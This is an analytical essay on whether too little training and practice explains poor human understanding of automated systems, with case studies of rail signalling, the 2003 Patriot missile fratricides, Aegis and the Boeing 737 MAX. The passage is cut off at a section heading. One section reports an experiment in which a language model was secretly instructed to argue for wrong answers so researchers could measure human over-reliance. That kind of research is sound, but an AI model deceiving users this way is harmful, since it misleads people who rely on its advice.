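# Lack of training and practice as a cause of poor understanding of automated systems

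## What it means to understand an automated system's limits, and how practice teaches it

An automated system selects information, makes decisions or controls a process that a person would otherwise handle. Examples include autopilots, programs that set routes for trains, and language models that suggest diagnoses. With most of these systems, a person still monitors the system, accepts or rejects what it proposes, and takes over when it fails. To do that well, the person has to know when the system is likely to fail, and people often misjudge this. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) describes a DC-10 airliner that touched down at Kennedy Airport about halfway along the runway and some 50 knots too fast. A faulty automatic throttle was probably responsible, and the crew, apparently not watching the airspeed, never noticed. People can also trust automation too little.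 *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

One proposed explanation for poor understanding of an automated system is that people have had too little training and practice with it, especially practice in which the system goes wrong. This explanation is attractive because an organisation can add training to a system it has already bought. It is also easy to invoke after an accident, since almost anyone who made a mistake could have had more training. It therefore needs to be stated precisely before it can be tested against evidence.

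### The claim

*Autonomous Horizons* is a US Air Force report whose lead author, Greg Zacharias, was the service's chief scientist from 2015 to 2018. Pages 19 and 20 list six reasons why people may fail to trust an autonomous system properly. Five concern the machine or how people work with it: the machine solves problems in ways no human would, it cannot explain its solutions, it does not detect its own faults or changes in its surroundings, it and its users lack a shared understanding of the goal, and they communicate through unnatural channels. The other reason is "lack of applicable training and exercises". Zacharias and colleagues argue that people who seldom train and practise with a system have few chances to learn how it solves problems and what it can and cannot do. They therefore have few chances to learn its "trust envelope", defined as "where it can be trusted and where it cannot".

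The claim is that practice produces understanding, which in turn produces an appropriate level of trust in the system. But someone may work with a machine for years without learning why it behaves as it does, or may know its limits and still rely on it beyond them. The passage cites no experiment for either step, so it is best read as a hypothesis from experienced people.

The claim also covers both high trust in an unreliable system and low trust in a reliable one. Later in the report, Zacharias and colleagues return to the list and expand the training item with a diagram that sets a person's trust against the system's reliability. These two errors are two of its four corners. Their remedy includes joint training, in which people and machine carry out the task together as they will in use.

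### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

A trust envelope is a set of conditions, whereas a mental model is a person's working picture of how the system solves problems, which they use to predict what it will do. Imagine an aid that identifies approaching ships from camera images. An operator can memorise part of its envelope ("good in clear weather, poor in fog") without knowing why it holds. An operator who also knows that the aid works from a camera can infer that it will do poorly in smoke or spray, or with a dirty lens, even though no instructor mentioned these. Psychologists call this transfer, meaning that people apply what they learned in training to new situations and to real work.

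Trust is also distinct from reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Reliance is what operators do with the aid's output, whether they follow, check or override it, regardless of how they say they feel about it. It also depends on factors other than trust, such as time and workload. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do the job by hand.

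Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the system's capability, tends to lead to misuse, which is relying on the system when that isn't warranted. Trust that falls short of the system's capability tends to lead to disuse, which is rejecting a system that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms "misuse" and "disuse" to the field. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's reliability changes from one condition to another. A person with poor resolution trusts a system about as much in the conditions where it performs worst as in those where it performs best.

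Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes a commission error by acting on the aid's wrong output, such as a misidentified ship. An operator makes an omission error by never looking for a ship because the aid did not flag it.

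### Being right on average and wrong in fog

Some arithmetic shows why calibration alone is a weak goal. Suppose the ship aid is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, while the operator working alone is right 80% of the time in both. Four in five cases occur in clear weather.

| What the operator does | Clear weather (80% of cases) | Fog (20% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
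| Always follows the aid | 98% right | 60% right | 90.4% right |
| Never follows the aid | 80% right | 80% right | 80% right |
| Follows it only in clear weather | 98% right | 80% right | 94.4% right |

An operator who believes that the aid is right about 90% of the time is correct, and their trust is well calibrated on average. But if that is all the operator knows, the sensible policy is to always follow the aid, because an operator working alone is right only 80% of the time. In fog, this policy doubles the error rate from 20% to 40%. In a thousand cases the operator makes 96 mistakes, 80 of them in fog. Following the aid only in clear weather would reduce the total to 56.

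This operator lacks resolution. To gain the extra four points, the operator has to know that fog matters, recognise it, and be willing to stop relying on a tool that has been right nearly every time until then.

The gain from knowing an aid's limits depends on whether the operator can do better where the aid fails. If an operator would misidentify exactly the same ships in fog as the aid does, knowing that the aid errs in fog would not improve the choice between following it and overruling it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes a more general claim that calibration does not matter when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated. It also notes conflicting experimental results on whether well-calibrated people perform better. So training that improves someone's understanding but not their results may still have worked, since the person may have had no better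 option.

### A description, practice, and practice with failures

Employers and manufacturers can give the operator three rather different things, and the word "training" covers all of them.

The simplest way to teach operators a system's limits is to describe them in a manual, a lecture, or a warning that the aid "may be less accurate in poor visibility". A description can include conditions too rare for operators to encounter during practice. However, it does not show them what a failure looks like while they are using the system, or how thick fog must be before the warning applies.

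Practice while the system works teaches users the controls, the timing and the normal pattern of outputs. It also teaches them to expect the system to be right, which new users may already do. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) note in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* that people who have not yet seen a machine perform commonly assume it is perfect. Practice without failures gives them no reason to revise that assumption.

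Failure exposure is practice while the system fails. The learner has to notice and handle real or staged failures, which a warning alone does not require. Experiments with process-control operators have tested how much this adds. The risk is that learners may come to trust the system too little. Lucas and colleagues also report that one visible error is enough to end a user's blind faith in a machine. If the ship operator sees the aid fail once in fog and stops using it in all weather, accuracy falls from 90.4% to 80%. Failure exposure therefore has to teach learners when the system is likely to fail, as well as that it can.

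### Why ordinary practice seldom reaches the rare failures

Enough ordinary practice will expose trainees to common failures, but seeing a rare one can take hundreds or thousands of runs. If each run independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a hundred runs that chance is 63%, so out of a hundred trainees who each complete a hundred runs, about 37 finish without seeing a failure. Raising the chance to 95% takes 299 runs. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the failure rate, so a system that fails once in a thousand runs needs about three thousand.

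A trainee who sees only one failure cannot tell whether the fog caused it, or the time of day, or nothing in particular. Anyone would need to see at least two failures to start to see a pattern, and it takes 473 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing two.

Failures usually cluster in certain conditions, so trainees' chances of seeing one depend on which conditions the training includes. Suppose one run in 40 is foggy, and the aid fails in 40% of foggy runs. Fog failures then make up 1% of all runs, as in the calculation above. A school that trains only on clear days will never produce one, however many runs it schedules. An instructor who knows about the fog and stages it needs only six foggy runs for a 95% chance of showing the trainee a failure, compared with 299 runs at the 1% rate. This is the best argument for failure exposure, but the instructor can stage only the failures that somebody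 already knows about.

Trainees must also be able to tell when the system has failed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a model that had been secretly instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell helpful models from unhelpful ones, accepting a helpful model's position 67% of the time and an unhelpful one's 21%. Those who never saw the correct answers did not learn to do this, and accepted the unhelpful model's position 48% of the time and the helpful one's 38%.

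The instructions had told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this general warning was no substitute for feedback. The study is an extreme case because the model was trying to persuade participants, which a faulty throttle does not do. Still, much ordinary work resembles the condition without feedback. An operator who accepts a wrong identification of a ship in fog may never learn what the ship really was, and so will remember the run as another success.

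### How researchers measure calibration

To find out whether training has improved someone's grasp of a system, a researcher has to measure it. There are three common ways.

The simplest method is a questionnaire, in which people rate statements such as "I trust the system" on a scale or estimate how often the system is right. A second method scores reliance separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a current version of this scheme. It calls following correct advice "correct adherence" and overriding wrong advice "corrective override." The corresponding mistakes are "detrimental override" (rejecting correct advice) and "detrimental adherence" (following wrong advice). A third method records how people check the system by tracking how often they look at the raw data, where they look, and how long they leave the system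 unattended.

These measures can give opposite results for the same person. The ship operator who always follows the aid, and who estimates that it is right "about 90%" of the time, gets full marks for calibration, 100% for correct adherence and above 90% for overall accuracy, but zero for corrective override. Only the corrective override score shows that the operator never corrects the aid's errors, and a study that reported simple agreement with the aid would have missed this.

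Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue against using trust ratings or simple agreement rates to judge whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person who goes along with a highly accurate system will score well on agreement without telling good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and kept 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the evidence on people who know their work and their system is much thinner than the size of the literature suggests.

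Experimental data also show a split between how much people say they trust an automated aid and how they use it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid. Over six blocks of trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings stayed flat in both groups. But their willingness to change an answer to match the aid rose slightly in the first group and fell slightly in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, though the difference between them was.

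In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants recognized that their adviser was unreliable, but many still followed it. It had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and participants had seen the right answer each time. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% sided with it in the fifth conversation. The researchers had chosen a question on which each participant felt unsure, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Lee and See report an older and even stranger result, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency to complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%.

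Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. To call an operator complacent, a researcher therefore needs to know how much checking was warranted, because a failure during the operator's shift is not enough to show complacency. The right amount of checking depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure would do, and what else the operator could have done with the time.

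Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to applying the idea of calibration too broadly. Calibration presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system, and a problem whose goals and options nobody disputes. The ship aid meets all three conditions, as do most of the machines for which psychologists first developed the idea, but advice on a career or a treatment often meets none. The objection is sound, but it is more about whether some systems have limits that anyone could write down than about whether training helps people find a system's limits.

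### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Most of this research comes from laboratories, where volunteers spend an hour with an invented machine. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, went to four British signalling centres, where signallers work with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a program that sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which late train goes first. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect a poor decision, usually by setting a route before ARS can or by blocking ARS on one stretch of track.

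The researchers observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS, for 90 minutes each, and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% across all the workstations. It also varied, though less widely, between signallers on the same workstation at the same hour with nearly the same trains. Afterwards each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS.

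The statistical tests covered 19 of the signallers. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to colleagues on the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they trusted ARS, understood how it works, and understood why it makes the decisions it does. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence. In laboratory studies, reliability and competence usually matter most to trust, but here the main difference was understanding. This is probably because every signaller already knew how competent ARS was and roughly when to trust it. They agreed that it performs well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it performs well when the service is disrupted.

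That correlation fits the second link of the Air Force claim, from understanding to trust, but does not establish it, because it cannot show which came first. Signallers who understand ARS may come to trust it, or signallers who are content to let it run may come to feel that they understand it. A third factor, such as temperament or the habits of a particular signalling centre, could produce both. The understanding was also self-reported, and nobody tested whether signallers who claimed to know why ARS does things could predict what it would do next. Nor did the researchers judge whether interventions were right, so stepping in rarely could reflect good calibration or complacency. Balfe and colleagues raise the possibility of complacency because the signallers who found ARS easy to understand also spent more time not attending to the trains.

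The numbers are also small. The study tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. About three of these would reach significance by chance, and the study found nine that did. One signaller intervened at very different rates on two trouble-free days at the same workstation.

The study provides less evidence about the first link, from practice to understanding, because it did not compare signallers with more and less training. But of the three statements on understanding, signallers with at least five years of practice gave the lowest ratings to the one about *why* ARS makes its decisions. This suggests that long experience had taught them what ARS does more surely than why it does it. If ARS had displayed its intentions, they might have learned the reasons in a month.

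### Other causes of the same mistakes

That last possibility is a rival explanation. When someone trusts a machine in the wrong place, there are at least five possible causes: lack of practice, poor design, poor displays, workload and incentives. A useful first test is to question the operator away from the job. Training could fill the gap if the operator does not know that the aid works poorly in fog, but an operator who answers correctly and then follows the aid in fog on the next shift has some other problem.

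A poorly designed system behaves in ways that few people could learn to predict, however long they practised. It may switch modes for no obvious reason, or fail in conditions that have nothing visible in common. More training can compensate for some of this, which makes it hard to separate poor design from poor training after an accident. Investigators can correctly conclude that better training would have prevented the accident, even when a better design would have made that training unnecessary.

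When displays are poor, an operator may be able to learn how the system behaves but cannot see what it is doing when it matters. Knowing how fog affects the system does not help if the screen shows a confident identification and no picture. Zacharias and colleagues list complexity and poor interface design alongside lack of training as reasons operators misread a system's state.

Workload is the best documented rival explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An operator may therefore understand the system very well but have no time to use that knowledge. According to a summary of the review, the problem affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training does not remove it. Both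 findings count directly against the training hypothesis, but the second depends on what "simple" means, since a hundred smooth runs are very different practice from a course of staged failures. Relying on a weak aid can even be the right choice for a busy person, since it may free attention for something more important, as the National Academies report notes.

Incentives can lead operators who understand an aid's limits to act as if they didn't. If a harbour authority records every delay but rarely discovers a misidentified ship, an operator who checks every identification the aid makes in fog will look slow, while one who accepts them all will look efficient. Both may know the aid's limits equally well. More practice with the aid would not change either operator's behaviour, but changing how the authority keeps records might.

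## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators blamed the crews' training, as well as the software, the aircraft's identification equipment, the communications and the rules for opening fire. Poor training therefore explains only part of what happened.

### What the Patriot does and what its crew decides

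A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and software classifies each one by characteristics such as its flight path and whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. In the van, an officer, usually a lieutenant, makes the firing decisions, an assistant helps, and a third soldier handles communications. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

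Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode's firing logic to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). He argues that the logic did not suit Patriot, which works in lower, more crowded airspace where mistaken identity is far more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. The Army left the war very confident in the automatic mode and kept using it.

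In that mode, the crew's main task is to use information the software lacks to judge whether it has classified a target correctly, and to stop the shot if the classification is wrong.

### The Tornado, 22 March

The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw on its screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The crew fired, killing both airmen instantly.

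According to the ministry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. Ten seconds would hardly be enough time to check a target's speed or call another unit, which a crew might do in a minute. The ministry's figure is probably better, since it comes from a Royal Air Force board of inquiry that had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The board also found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

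The crew was fully trained by the Army's standards. But the board found that the training had focused on generic threats and had neglected both the threats specific to Iraq and how to identify false alarms. The training had also taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". More of the same training might have made the crew quicker to fire.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

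After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. As Hawley describes it, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone made a launcher ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over south-central Iraq. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), produced for a Dallas television station, reconstructs what happened on the ground, partly from unnamed Army sources. A battery's screens showed a ballistic missile launched inside Iraq and heading for the battery. Battalion headquarters saw the same track, and the officer directing the battle there ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. According to Hawley, this officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher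 fired. The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but by Riggs's account the missiles had launched before anyone could look.

Accounts differ on what the radar had picked up. Hawley writes that interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft instead of a missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military inquiry concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not specify which. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

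Hawley does not know whether the officer at headquarters was unaware that "ready" would mean "fire" or forgot it under pressure. If the officer was unaware, that was a gap in training. If the officer forgot, more practice might have helped, but so would a system that did not turn an order to prepare into an order to shoot.

The battalion had seen many false alarms before the invasion. Riggs, who was with it in Kuwait, repeatedly watched false missile tracks appear. Once, a contractor ran into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and they said afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had earlier had similar problems, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The contractor's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. So the soldiers knew that the system showed missiles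 that were not there, but they could not reliably tell these from real ones. The track on 2 April reportedly looked unlike any false one they had seen.

Two other episodes in Riggs's account suggest that time and trust in the system also mattered. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for White's flight leader changed to a missile on a second battery's screen. That battery had orders to launch, but it was further back, so its officers had time to examine the flight data, and they did not fire. The next day, the screen of the battery that had shot down White showed fifteen missiles at once, and the crew lost contact with headquarters. They had authority to shoot, but their commanders no longer trusted the system enough to act. Riggs's sources believed that these tracks were friendly aircraft, so holding fire was probably right, but a crew that disbelieves every missile warning cannot defend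 against a real missile.

### What Hawley's inquiry found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the Army had got into this position. Hawley's team read the classified inquiry reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley reports that US Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the invasion, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft.

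The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties, or one mistaken shooting for every 20,500. Yet real missiles were so rare that the two mistaken shootings made up nearly a fifth of all engagements. A crew that had heard, correctly, that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile could still trust a missile symbol far too much. The crew also needed to know how often a missile symbol was false. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a large share of missile symbols can be false even if the software rarely makes a mistake.

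Hawley traces the problem to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether the operators could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified targets, but training and procedures did not cover this. Patriot units had also developed a culture of "unwarranted trust in automation", and their training made it worse. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by mastering routines. Evaluators judged them on the same routines, so crews that passed believed they were ready for combat, although they had little practice in solving unfamiliar problems or judging whether the system was wrong.

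The crews also had little time to learn. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco estimated in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006) that a US officer could qualify to make firing decisions after about eight months, including as little as four months of training on the job. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40. Hawley and colleagues noted that a trainee could pass every task in sequence and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle as a whole.

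The inquiry makes a strong case that the Army failed to teach crews what its own tests had revealed, but it offers weaker evidence of what the crews in the two shootings believed. Hawley's team was explaining known disasters to a general who already suspected too much trust in automation, and it could not compare the crews with better-trained ones facing the same tracks. Hawley had also drafted a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automation in air defence, and hindsight could not have shaped that warning. After the war, a senior member of the Army's investigating team said the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But it dealt with automation's effects on people in general, so its accuracy does not show that training in particular was to blame.

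### Why a poorly trained crew makes the system fully automatic

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated system. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. To stop a wrong shot, the soldiers must suspect that the classification is wrong, know what information would show whether it is, find that information and act in time. If they never suspect an error, the system fires at everything it classifies as a missile, as it would without a crew.

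Switching to semi-automatic mode does not solve this problem by itself, because a soldier who approves every recommendation adds a delay without exercising any judgement. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says that in practice this sometimes meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

Human control requires competent operators, but Hawley has come to doubt that training can always produce them. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are bad at staying alert through long, uneventful watches and then understanding a situation within moments. He writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect. If so, better training would have reduced the danger in 2003 but not removed it.

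### Failed signals, broad criteria and isolated batteries

The Royal Air Force board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, one of which covered both firing doctrine and crew training. According to the Ministry of Defence, the programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have could have been much narrower. The Tornado's planned route home also took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

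The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted IFF signal would have prevented the shooting. The aircraft might also have identified itself through a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation also blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

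The crew had few ways to discover the mistake. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown a friendly aircraft returning. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the whole air defence system, whose parts did not reliably share information. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

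A working transponder would have saved the Tornado whatever the crew believed about the software, so in that sense its failure explains the shooting better than the crew's training does. But crews are there partly because transponders and software sometimes fail, and this crew had not learned to look for false alarms. Even a more suspicious crew would have had little to check the track against. Its best option would have been to wait and see whether the track changed. Instructors can teach crews to wait, but Army doctrine was to engage early, and waiting could have got the crew killed if the missile had been real.

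### What the Army changed

In October 2004, Hawley's team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the work so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it raise the level of expertise it required of crews. The team advised developers to test the system until they knew where it became unreliable and why. It said the Army should then tell crews frankly about those weaknesses and train them in situations that exposed the weaknesses. The team warned against simply adding the 2003 incidents to the training scenarios, because the next failure might be different. It also doubted whether even well-prepared operators could learn to trust the system in some situations and not in others, and called for more research on this.

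The Army did make changes. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, describes a new control, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaces the risky practice of putting launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the Army also added oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system is not always right. Trainees now practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system's classifications.

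Hawley's team and the Air Defense School demonstrated a course in which expert instructors coached crews through repeated practice with feedback. According to the 2011 article, the results were positive, but units later acquired extra training equipment while the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. By 2017, training courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

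Tests of later Patriot software suggest that the problem persisted. Before a 2006 test, Hawley found that crews were completing their scheduled training without reaching the required performance. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when unscripted events put crews in situations they had not trained for. This suggests that practising particular failures did not prepare crews for different ones. But Hawley gives no error rates, and the crews also lacked experience, so it is hard to say whether the content or the amount of training was to blame.

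The combat record in Iraq also cannot show whether crews improved. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews launched no more Patriots during the invasion, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

More than a decade after the shootings, the US Army Research Institute tested a computer course meant to teach new crew members how experts make firing decisions. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the course's development and the test.

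The course has five modules of increasing difficulty, set in a fictional war in the southeastern United States. Trainees look at a series of still radar images with information about the enemy, the terrain, the time available and the state of their own equipment. They decide what to do, or rank several options, and select the facts that most influenced them. The program scores their answers by how closely they match those of a panel of Patriot experts. Early modules explain the experts' reasoning after each decision. Later ones give less direct feedback, and poor choices lead to disasters in the story, after which trainees can try again.

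Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg took the course in a single session, spending an average of 2 hours and 13 minutes on the modules. Sixteen were enlisted Patriot operators and four were warrant officers. None were commissioned officers, although lieutenants usually make the firing decisions. The average score was 76% in the first module, 64% in the second and between 42% and 53% in the last three. The later modules were harder, so the drop in scores doesn't measure whether the soldiers were learning.

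The main evidence that the course helped comes from the soldiers' own ratings of their skills before and after it. They reported statistically significant improvement in six of eleven areas, including setting priorities among targets and anticipating what hostile aircraft would do. The area most relevant to the 2003 shootings was countering the "erroneous classification of tracks". The average rating there rose from 3.72 to 4.33 on a scale from 0 to 7, which Graves and colleagues did not count as significant. The soldiers' earlier training had also covered this area less consistently than most. Only six of the twenty said that it had always required them to analyse information to counter such errors.

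The study by Graves and colleagues can't show that the trainer was effective, although they concluded that it appeared to be. The study had no comparison group, no test of the same skill before and after training, and no later check on performance in a Patriot van. The scores measure decision skill only as agreement with experts, and even that was open to dispute because some soldiers disagreed with the experts' answers. One commented that their battery's procedures called for something else.

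The study did not measure whether soldiers understood the automation. The developers left the Patriot's processing out of the course, partly because much of it is classified and partly so that trainees could concentrate on the air battle. The course may help soldiers reason about what an enemy is doing, but it could not teach them how the real software misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a missile.

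While developing the course, the researchers also saw that expert teams put crews through simulated air battles before overseas missions, introducing new problems as they went. This was much closer to what Hawley had wanted than a fixed drill. But the researchers saw that junior soldiers often filled the assistant's post, which normally belonged to a sergeant, and in one unit a private routinely held it.

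### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy has a comparable system, Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army manages Patriot with how the Navy manages Aegis. It describes the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently depending on their doctrine, training, certification and procedures, and that these choices can lead them to rely too much on automation.

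The Navy's approach did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In Kahn and colleagues' Aegis case, bias against the automation caused harm.

After the Vincennes shooting, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how to train its crews. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded, among other things, that training should teach crews to adapt when a situation does not fit the routine, and that crews should train as teams as well as individually. The Army no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an air battle, so for the 2006 software test it added a larger command post to the Patriot battalion. In doing so it drew on the Navy's organisation, as the post was similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

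The comparison makes it plausible that organisation matters, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from training, because the two services also differ in equipment, missions, staffing and command arrangements. Israel would make a better comparison, since its crews also operate the Patriot and train for more than three times as long. But Hawley and colleagues give only the length of Israeli training, not how often Israeli crews catch the system's mistakes.

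## Boeing 737 MAX pilots and a control function they were not trained on

Unlike the Patriot crews, who knew that their software classified targets but had not been taught when it went wrong, most Boeing 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the automatic function involved in two crashes until after the first. The function pushed the nose down before both crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. Regulators had circulated a written description of the failure before the Ethiopian flight, so the accidents allow a rough comparison between knowing nothing about a failure and having only read about it.

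### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, the Next Generation. Boeing's tests during design showed that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

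KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account of the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the controls to feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the 737 Next Generation that pilots switching from the older aircraft would not need simulator training.

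MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor read far too high, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which moved the stabiliser too. But using the switches reset MCAS, and if the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilot let go. Each activation moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. The stabiliser had 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, so two full activations without correction would reach the limit. If a pilot trimmed back a little less than MCAS had trimmed forward, the stabiliser ended up further nose-down each time. To stop MCAS from acting again, the pilots had to move two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim motor. They then had to trim with a hand wheel.

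The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit. The crew faced several warnings at once, none of which identified the faulty sensor. Boeing had intended the MAX to display a message when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. Pilots trained on earlier 737s knew the message, so its absence could reasonably have misled them into thinking the sensors agreed.

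### How MCAS came to be left out of the manuals

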